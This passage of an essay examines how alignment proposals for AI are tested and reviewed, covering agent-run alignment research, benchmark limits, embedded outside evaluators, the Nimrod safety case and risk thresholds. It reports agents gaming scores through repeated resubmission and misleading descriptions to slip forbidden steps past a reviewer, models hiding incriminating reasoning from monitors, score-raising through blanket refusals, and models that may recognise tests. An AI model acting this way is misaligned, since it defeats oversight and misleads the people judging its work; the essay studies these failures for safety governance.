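The improvements carried over to new tests. For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also tried selected methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements persisted. They then used Petri, the tool in which one AI model invents situations to tempt another, and found less misbehaviour for almost every fault. Petri was the more independent test, because they had used the unseen benchmark to choose which methods to examine further but had not used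 Petri to choose anything.

Twenty-eight alignment researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, supplied ideas for comparison. They had up to eight hours for each idea and covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers never saw a result and could not revise their ideas, while each of the agents' winning scores was the best of about 150 attempts. The optimizer's curse therefore inflates the agents' scores, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

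### The cost to general ability

Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. But they tested each ability with only 200 or 300 questions, and a drop generally had to exceed 11 to 13 percentage points before it disqualified a method. Their appendix shows that instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The winning method for reward hacking also lowered arithmetic scores by 10 points.

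Instruction-following fell in all ten runs. Each fall was within the margin of error, but such a consistent pattern is hard to attribute to chance, even though several runs used the same starting model. In one version of the study's abstract, the methods work "while preserving general capability", and in another the wording is "largely preserving". The second wording is closer to the evidence, though a developer might not consider a ten-point loss in instruction-following small.

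### What a good benchmark score leaves open

The study also compared benchmark scores with Petri's results more closely for two faults. Petri's judge scores the worst behaviour in a conversation from 1 to 10, with 1 the safest. For prompt injection, the winning method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1. For deception, the winning method lowered it only from 7.5 to 5.7, although it had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did about as well, lowering it to 5.4. Choosing the method with the highest benchmark score brought no visible benefit in the deception audit and very little in the prompt injection audit. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods per fault, so they leave open whether the gains level off.

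Using several benchmarks was essential. When a team of agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, its winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but 2% and minus 12% on two others. In a similar experiment with jailbreaks, some methods raised their scores by making the model refuse almost all requests, including harmless ones. Chen and colleagues rejected those methods using a separate check for excessive refusals, which someone had to think of beforehand.

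Benchmarks also exist only for faults that people already know about. Agents have nothing to improve when a fault first appears in a more capable model or is too rare to show up in tests. Other faults may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, so each trial would take much longer than 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say they didn't check whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks.

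Most of the study's checks also relied on Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and later looked for cheating, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the audits and judged them. If these models share a blind spot, they could miss the same flaw at every stage. The hidden benchmarks provide some protection because fixed rules score some of them, but an outside check by a team using different models and newly written tests would provide more.

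That search for cheating flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent deliberately exploited the optimizer's curse by resubmitting the same method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents copied the benchmark's format in their training data, or wrote misleading descriptions to get a forbidden step past the reviewer. Only one flagged attempt, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none produced a winning method.

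The true rate could be higher, because 2.4% includes only what the monitor caught. The monitor read the agents' written reasoning, where some of them stated their plans openly. Later models may be harder to catch this way. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

In a final experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit. The released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The result is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent test. Slater and colleagues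 had already found that Petri's scores can change greatly depending on the information its auditor has.

These results are a good reason to fund more automated research on known faults, since a failed attempt costs a few dollars and researchers can use a score to discard it. They are a much weaker reason to rely on a method to keep a new system safe.

### When there is no score to improve

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to handle judgements that no benchmark can settle. One is to train agents on a related task that people can check, and hope that the skill carries over. For example, developers could train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design an experiment to test whether another model is honest. Both tasks seem to require understanding why models behave as they do.

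Researchers don't yet know how to tell whether the skill has carried over. If people could reliably judge the new experiment, they could have trained the agent on it directly. Existing honesty tests may also measure the wrong thing, and then an agent could predict their results perfectly without learning much about honesty. Researchers would need either a theory of when skills carry over or a better way to judge the harder task.

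The other remedy, scalable oversight, tries to provide that better way by splitting a hard judgement into easier ones that people can check. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue about a claim until the dispute comes down to one point, which a human judges.

When evaluators break a question into smaller ones, some of the smaller questions may be nearly as hard as the original. To decide whether a lie detector will work on the next model, evaluators could ask whether its code is correct, whether its test included unfamiliar kinds of lie, and whether the next model will represent lies as today's models do. People can answer the first two, but the third contains most of the original problem. Current methods rely on one person being able to answer each small question correctly. They also lack a good way to combine uncertain answers that may share a mistake.

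Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing both remedies on problems whose answers are already known. Non-experts could use them to judge work that experts can assess reliably. Agents could also attempt research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. If a remedy failed these tests, a laboratory would have little reason to trust it on harder questions. Success would be encouraging, but the tests would only cover problems that people had been able to solve.

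### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can accept a proof from an author they don't trust if a computer can check it. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponentially longer to solve as it grows. Many results in computer science had assumed the hypothesis was true. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the work came with a proof in Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the 1970s. Those proofs also had Lean versions, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

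Both companies benefit from impressive results, but that hardly affects whether anyone should believe these ones. In a Lean proof, every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a program rejects the proof if any step doesn't, however confidently it is written. Readers have to trust the checking program and read the theorem and its definitions to make sure it is the one the author advertised. They don't have to follow the proof, so its length and strangeness matter much less. Training a model to pass this check is also safer than training it to satisfy a reviewer, because an argument that passes is a valid proof of the stated theorem.

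A computer could check parts of an alignment proposal, such as a proof that honest answers win a debate under stated assumptions, or the calculation that 300 honest answers without a false alarm support a 1% limit on the false alarm rate with 95% confidence. With a precise specification, it could also check that a program does what its authors describe, which would have exposed the lie detector's threshold error.

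A paper on the lie detector might also include a proof that if false statements always shift a model's activations by at least a certain amount in a certain direction, the detector will catch at least 95% of them. Lean could confirm that this conclusion follows, but not that the next model's activations will shift in that way, or that "false statement" in the theorem covers everything a laboratory would call a lie. If the activations don't shift that way, the theorem is still true, but it can't be used to predict how many lies the detector will catch.

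More mathematics doesn't remove this gap. Researchers could try to prove the assumption from a theory of how training shapes a model, but someone would then have to show that the theory describes real training. Experiments can provide evidence for the theory, but people have to judge whether that evidence is strong enough.

The proposer's incentives matter again because the proposer chooses the definitions and assumptions. An AI model trained on human approval may tend to choose ones that reviewers find plausible, whether or not they are true. Reviewers who no longer have to check the proof can spend that time examining those choices.

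## Who has the power to reject

A review gives little protection if the person who built a method also decides whether to use it. Suppose an AI company's interpretability team wants to use its lie detector to clear the company's next model for release. Someone has to argue for the detector, someone has to look for its flaws, and someone has to decide whether to use it. One executive could do all three quickly, and might know the detector better than anyone, but then nobody else could stop a mistake.

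Each way of dividing the work has drawbacks. Reviewers from elsewhere in the company lose time for their own research, and they may hesitate to hold up a colleague's project. Outside reviewers have fewer reasons to hesitate, but they must learn in weeks what the staff learned over years, and the company has to share confidential information with them. If reviewers can block a decision rather than only advise on it, the company has to accept delays and some false rejections, and it has a reason to tell the reviewers less.

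### One approval out of three

The rule for combining reviewers' opinions matters even when every reviewer is honest. Suppose three reviewers, each as accurate as before, independently judge all 800 proposals in the earlier programme, 16 of which are sound.

| What a proposal needs | Sound proposals accepted | Unsound proposals accepted | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval from any one reviewer | 15.9 | 212 | 7% |
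| Approval from two | 14.3 | 22 | 40% |
| Approval from all three | 8.2 | 0.8 | 91% |

If one approval is enough, the accepted proposals are worse than those a single reviewer would have picked, of which 14% were sound. A company that appoints its own reviewers and can try another when one rejects a proposal is effectively using this rule, even if it never pressures them. It could avoid the problem by letting someone else appoint the reviewers, or by publishing the name of everyone it asked to review the proposal.

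As with split scores, a funder can reasonably let one enthusiastic reviewer back an idea that the others dislike, but a laboratory deciding whether to rely on a method has better reason to let any one reviewer reject it.

### An aircraft that was "safe anyway"

Dividing the roles achieves little if nobody performs them, as the British military found with the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), which the government commissioned from the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably escaped during refuelling and touched a very hot air duct in a compartment beside a fuel tank. Design changes over several decades had created the danger.

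A safety case should have found it. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, wrote most of the case between 2001 and 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, reviewed it as independent adviser, and a team at the Ministry of Defence managed the project and decided whether to accept the work.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", including the risk of a fire from the hot duct. At handover meetings in 2004, its staff gave the impression that the work was finished and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project and did not read the company's reports carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the most important meeting, then supported the sign-off without having read any of the reports. The ministry's team later classified the remaining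 hazards itself and marked the duct fire as "tolerable".

According to Haddon-Cave, almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork confirming what they already believed. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. He thought this should have warned them, but the dangerous duct stayed in use. He concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the crash.

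Anyone who read the reports could have seen the open hazards, so catching this failure took no unusual skill. A rule against signing off a case with open hazards would have forced the ministry's team to explain itself. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents, called "risk cases" to discourage readers from assuming safety, and more independence for the people who judge whether military aircraft are fit to fly. The ministry set up a separate Military Aviation Authority in 2010.

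Alignment reviewers also have to worry about flaws of unknown kinds, but they can still fail as the Nimrod reviewers did. A famous reviewer with two days to read a 186-page risk report may contribute little beyond their name.

### Reviewers inside the company

Each leading laboratory has its own reviewers. Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff advises the company's leaders, who make the decisions. A Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general accepted in October 2025, this committee can halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would permit it.

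Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate. They reported their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. Anthropic also has employees criticise its risk reports. When Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, two other named employees reviewed it, and the company published their review alongside an external review.

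Google DeepMind described two internal bodies in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (April 2025). A council led by company co-founder Shane Legg recommends safety measures for very capable systems. A Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by two senior managers, checks research and projects against the company's AI principles.

Of these bodies, OpenAI's board committee has the clearest power to overrule management. Anthropic's trust could replace directors, but that is a slow way to stop a release. All of these bodies depend on employees for most of their information.

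Insiders at the company behind a proposal hear about the experiments that failed and can ask a colleague why a chart includes only three models, which helps them judge it. But their salaries, shares and friendships are tied to that company. An insider may also have spent years on a rival method, which would motivate them to look for flaws but also bias them against the proposal.

Yudkowsky would give the best-informed insider much more power. His *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which he wrote in 2017 and Yudkowsky (2022) made public five years later, sets out what a project needs before anyone should trust it to build an AI system with human-level general abilities:

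- a trustworthy chain of command, with both legal and practical control of the technology
- the ability to keep its research secret
- security strong enough to stop foreign intelligence agencies from stealing its code
- leaders and staff with a credible commitment to the common good
- someone able to invent deep new alignment measures, in a project where everyone expects alignment to be extremely hard
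- enough resources to stay well ahead of less careful competitors, so that it can afford to spend time on safety

The person who can invent the alignment measures must also have technical control of the project, or enough political capital that nobody can realistically overrule them. This would prevent an executive with a release date from outvoting the only person who sees the flaw. But someone has to recognise that person first, and people who disagree about alignment proposals will probably also disagree about who has good judgement. If the project picks the wrong person, few outsiders will be able to notice because the project is secret. In 2017 Yudkowsky's institute said it knew of no project that met all its conditions.

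### Desks for outsiders

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. That changed after OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outsiders access like its employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

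Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received equipment and workspace at the company. They have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it considers them justified.

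In November, OpenAI signed up METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had already asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay can stop attackers from exploiting a weakness, but it can also let a company release a model before the public learns what the assessors found.

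The agreements differ in what each assessor may examine and report. The details below come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the contract terms that Mowshowitz (2026) collects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
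| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and incidents, with access like an employee's | Redactions in narrow, agreed categories; no veto |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI's general right to redact and to request delay |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six staff, four months) | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | As above, but OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable; employees' remarks need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence |
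| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | As above, and no results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inside of models during training | OpenAI's general right to redact and to request delay; it writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These terms are looser than OpenAI's earlier ones. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said that it reviewed and approved assessors' publications, and its sample contract required written approval, so assessors under those terms couldn't credibly threaten to publish.

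In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026), critics said that OpenAI had fallen well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She values conversations with employees because they can point out what evaluators are missing. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

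Transluce's agreement has one feature worth copying in the others. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee receives Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. An assessor with no power to refuse can therefore inform people who have that power, even when the public can't see the evidence.

### How independent an outsider can be

Most of these evaluators have reduced the most obvious conflict of interest, which is financial. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing power, devices and workspace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, though METR used free access to the company's models. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate.

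A harder problem is that the company decides which evaluators it works with again. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member, decides on requests for more access, and will negotiate a larger assessment with Transluce in 2027. An evaluator whose reputation depends on access may be reluctant to risk losing it.

Gyges (2026) answers no to the question in his title, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* He thinks METR has too few staff, and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows it. He adds that some METR staff have such close ties to Anthropic's staff that an accountant with similar ties would not be allowed to audit the company. METR had already disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

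METR has never claimed the powers that Gyges finds missing, and an older METR note says it had not meant to claim to audit anyone or provide meaningful oversight. But Anthropic compares the arrangement to examiners who work inside large banks. A bank cannot remove its examiners, because the law put them there. A government could protect AI evaluators in the same way by appointing them, paying them from a levy on the companies and guaranteeing their access. Evaluators would then no longer face the threat of losing access, but officials would have to pick competent ones, and Soares's doubts about regulators apply to that choice as well.

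### Agreeing with the conclusion and doubting the methods

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what outsiders can achieve without a veto. In March 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work (METR, 2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. It worried that the model might have recognised the tests. Its confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

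That is useful evidence, but no one has it before the first release. It is also of little help in judging rare failures. The Nimrod, for example, had 30 years of apparently reassuring experience.

METR reached a similar verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from its models' misalignment low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

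Both reviews assess models and risk reports, not whether a particular alignment proposal works. But they show that an evaluator can accept a model as safe enough while distrusting the methods its developer used to align it. A laboratory therefore can't present METR's agreement as support for its alignment training. The agreement will also apply less as models become more capable, since limited capability was the main reason for it.

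The October verdict also depends on who has the burden of proof. Critics could not have shown that the models were dangerous, and Anthropic could not have ruled out misalignment using its report, so whichever side had the burden would have failed. The decider should assign that burden before anyone sees the evidence, because a company with a model ready for release will find it more natural to choose the standard that is easier for it to meet. If the burden is on the proposer, the company may not use the lie detector to clear a model until someone has shown that it works on that model, even if the reviewers run out of time.

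### What readers could not see

A second METR assessment, published in November, covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews. They found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this report, a broader right than the one it had announced in October, which covered only narrow categories.

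When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to supply the missing material. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White acknowledged that withholding it made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". A legislature that might one day regulate the company therefore has METR's conclusions but must take much of the evidence on trust.

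Access did let METR catch one instance of favourable presentation. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private report, the company's best estimate was only slightly under two. Anthropic thought the true figure was probably lower still, but conceded that it might be above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

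The difference matters because Anthropic had set early warning thresholds. METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could defend every word of its public sentence, but only a reader with both versions could see what it left out.

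### A shelved model and three dismissals

Companies sometimes reject their own products. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was permitted to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

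So a company can set a standard, test a model against it and give up a launch when the model fails. That is evidence in favour of letting insiders decide, since they had the tests, the model and the authority to act at once. But this was one of the easier refusals, because the model misbehaved visibly. It is harder for a laboratory to refuse when a model has passed every test and a reviewer argues that the tests are no good. Outsiders cannot count how often reviewers raised such objections and were overruled.

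The following month OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust", said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company objected to the manner of communicating with METR, and Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

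It is unclear from the public record who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and some of its secrets would help attackers. But the case shows a weakness in any system that relies on employees to tell outsiders what they haven't been shown. If management alone decides whether a conversation broke the rules, careful employees will say less, including some who know that a favoured alignment method failed its last three tests. The people who hear such disputes should be able to examine the confidential material and should not report to the managers whose project is being criticised. A board committee could hear them. Employees would also need a written rule on what they may tell an evaluator.

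### Permission to ask

A company can limit a review long before it redacts anything, so a lack of redactions doesn't prove that the review was open. Early in 2026 METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies made no redactions that mattered to its conclusions, apart from those the report noted.

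Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the report at METR, gives a less reassuring account on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The evaluators had to plan their argument about risk in advance and then write questions obviously connected to it. They could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read, but they couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, even though the answer might have raised a concern nobody had thought of. A friend of hers compared this to checking a building's security by asking "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" without seeing the blueprints. Lawyers and communications staff also checked the companies' replies.

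Confidentiality also kept METR's staff from helping each other. For months, only a small group could see and discuss all the information. In a separate exercise, one employee worked alone for three weeks and had to hide the work's progress from a manager. When the evaluators could talk to more of their peers, new considerations came up immediately. A company that controls who can see and discuss its information can therefore lower the quality of a review even if it answers every question truthfully and deletes nothing important.

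Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators confirm or refute specific safety claims made by developers. This gives a review a clear question, much like the agreed test for the lie detector. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra doubts that the field is ready for this, because companies don't usually make claims precise enough to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape control. She thinks researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it in public before auditors can apply a standard. On this view, an auditor who checks only the claims a company chose to make may miss one it should have made.

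### Letting everyone look

*AI 2040: Plan A* proposes the most radical remedy. The AI Futures Project, a group known for its detailed forecasts, published this scenario as a recommendation. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, and AI companies adopt "total research transparency". Anyone could see almost everything that a company's researchers can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Companies would still protect customer data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

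Cotra thinks this would make alignment much easier to govern. Outsiders wouldn't have to guess in advance which information would be relevant. Researchers at competing companies, who may have the best expertise and the strongest motive to find a flaw, could check each other's alignment methods. A proposer would find it hard to report only the best three of 31 results if anyone could look up the other 28.

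She also acknowledges that companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She adds that companies might invest less in safety research if rivals could copy it for free, so governments might have to fund more of it.

A commenter on the scenario's announcement raised the more serious danger that open research might spread an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman system on modest hardware, which governments could not find or control. The commenter wanted governments to restrict what researchers may tell each other. Another participant replied that such restrictions would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to assess risks and safety cases. Someone else thought the danger smaller because most improvements in algorithms help only with enormous computing power. If that is wrong, open research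 could cause a catastrophe, even though it should also help reviewers prevent one.

Yudkowsky's conditions, by contrast, require a project that can keep its research secret. Secrecy is safer if dangerous ideas would spread quickly and a trustworthy group already controls them, but openness is better if the people in control are likely to be wrong about their own methods.

A laboratory may not have to choose between letting outsiders check an alignment proposal and keeping its training methods secret. If the proposal is a lie detector, for example, the company could publish the detector's code, its test models and every failed version without revealing how it trains its most capable models. Outsiders could then find most of the mistakes that are detectable without access to those models. To learn whether the detector works on them, some outsiders would still need to work inside the company,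 and someone with the power to reject the detector would have to read their findings.

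## Deciding whether to fund, wait, reject or rely on a proposal

Reviews, forecasts and tests can give the decider only a rough probability, not proof, that an alignment proposal works. Whether that probability is high enough depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

Suppose a grant costs 1 and a sound proposal returns 50 in the same units. If p is the chance that the proposal is sound, the expected return is 50p, so the grant is worth making when p is above 1/50, or 2%.

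A laboratory deciding whether to rely on a method has more to lose. Suppose refusing a sound method does 1 unit of harm and relying on an unsound one does 1,000. If p is the probability that the method is sound, the expected harm is p from refusing and 1,000 × (1 − p) from relying. Relying is better only when p/(1 − p) is above 1,000, which means p is above about 99.9%.

Suppose the lie detector has passed one review and, like the other proposals that survived the first review of 800, has a 14% chance of being sound. A grant of 1 would return 7 on average, so the funder should pay for more research. But a laboratory that relied on the detector to clear its next model would face an expected loss of 860, compared with 0.14 if it refused, so it should not rely on the detector.

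The numbers 50 and 1,000 are invented, but the verdict doesn't depend much on them. At 14%, the grant is worthwhile as long as a sound proposal returns more than about seven times its cost. Relying on the detector would make sense only if wrongly refusing it cost over six times as much as wrongly trusting it. (A funder with a limited budget needs a higher bar than 2%, because the money could go to a better proposal.)

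The intended use matters more. A laboratory might use the detector only to pick transcripts for a person to read, without treating the other transcripts as safe. If wrongly using it this way did a tenth as much harm as wrongly leaving it out, the threshold would be 9%, so a 14% chance would be enough.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends a similar principle, that the bar for heeding a warning should fall as the possible disaster grows. One of its examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched in 1986 against engineers' advice. The paper argues that those engineers had no large statistical trials, in reply to critics who might say that they had objective probabilities and that nobody has them for AI. It adds that risk managers always have to work with imprecise and contested estimates when doing nothing is also a choice.

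A harder objection is "Pascal's mugging", in which someone blocks any action by claiming that it has a tiny chance of causing an enormous disaster. The paper replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answer is good when the doubt about a method is 86%, but weaker when the doubt is 0.01% and a critic wants to raise the cost ratio from 1,000 to a million. Decision-makers should set the ratio before they know which proposal it would block.

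### Ten studies and one assumption

Estimating the probability that a system is safe usually requires many pieces of evidence. Suppose a laboratory thinks its next system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, then sees ten favourable studies. Each result is three times as likely if the system is safe as if it is unsafe. If the studies are independent, each one triples the odds of safety, which rise from 1:1 to 59,049:1. The remaining risk is about 0.002%, well below the 0.1% that the reliance threshold allows.

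Now suppose all ten studies assume that the model behaves in tests as it would anywhere else. After reading them, the laboratory still thinks there is a 20% chance that this assumption is false. If it is false, the studies are uninformative and the risk is still 50%. The overall risk is 0.8 × 0.002% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 10%, nearly 6,000 times higher than before. Ten more studies with the same assumption would leave the risk at about 10%, whereas halving the chance that the assumption is false would halve it.

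The 20% has to be the doubt after the results are in, because the results can change it. Suppose a safe system passes each study 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time, and the laboratory began with a 20% doubt about the assumption. If the assumption is false because the model recognises tests and always behaves well in them, it will pass all ten studies. If the assumption is true, even a safe system would pass all ten only 35% of the time. Ten passes therefore raise the doubt to 59% and the risk to 29%.

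The general formula comes from *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008):

risk = P(harm if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

In the paper's example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed report would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, the overall risk is just over one in a million, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

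A 99.9% safety threshold is very demanding. If a flawed argument would leave a 50% chance that the system is unsafe, the argument can have at most a 0.2% chance of being flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers don't warrant retraction. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, largely from rounding and transcription.

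Ord and colleagues suggest looking separately for mistakes in the theory, in the model that applies it to the case, and in the calculations. For the lie detector, the theory includes the idea that lies leave a readable trace. Counting role-play as lying would be a mistake in the model, and the wrongly set threshold was a mistake in calculation.

A second argument helps if it could be right when the first is wrong. Suppose two arguments each have a 4% chance of being flawed, and either would show on its own that the system is safe. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 0.16%, which is within the limit.

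Bowkis and colleagues worry that laboratories will misjudge how much their evidence overlaps, and so reach a badly mistaken conclusion from papers that are each correct within their stated uncertainty. In their example, ten papers suggest that the next AI agent isn't scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave. Evidence can also overlap because the AI agents doing the research share training data and weights, or because human reviewers share biases.

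Some overlaps between proposals are easy to spot, such as a shared interpretability technique. But comparing proposals in pairs isn't enough, because a group of them can be connected even when no two are correlated. The overlaps can also change suddenly. If the next agent learns to manipulate its own training, every proposal that relies on it being unable to do so will fail at once.

A laboratory could simplify the problem by using only a few key papers, but if an AI agent picks them, the laboratory has to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of each claim depends on the others. A network for the ten studies would include their common assumption and give the 10% figure, but a network can include only the connections that somebody thought of.

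They also propose "compactification", in which an agent produces a few new studies designed to capture the findings of a large body of research. The agent's score depends on how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from the new studies. People would have much less to check, but if the original papers shared a false assumption, the new studies would probably contain it too. A more direct approach is to test whether agents can combine overlapping evidence correctly, using sets of related events whose outcomes are known.

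### Safety cases and lists of ways to fail

A safety case divides its main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, which shows what the main claim depends on. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a case whose main claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That claim depends on two others: that the system wouldn't make attackers better at conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel ones.

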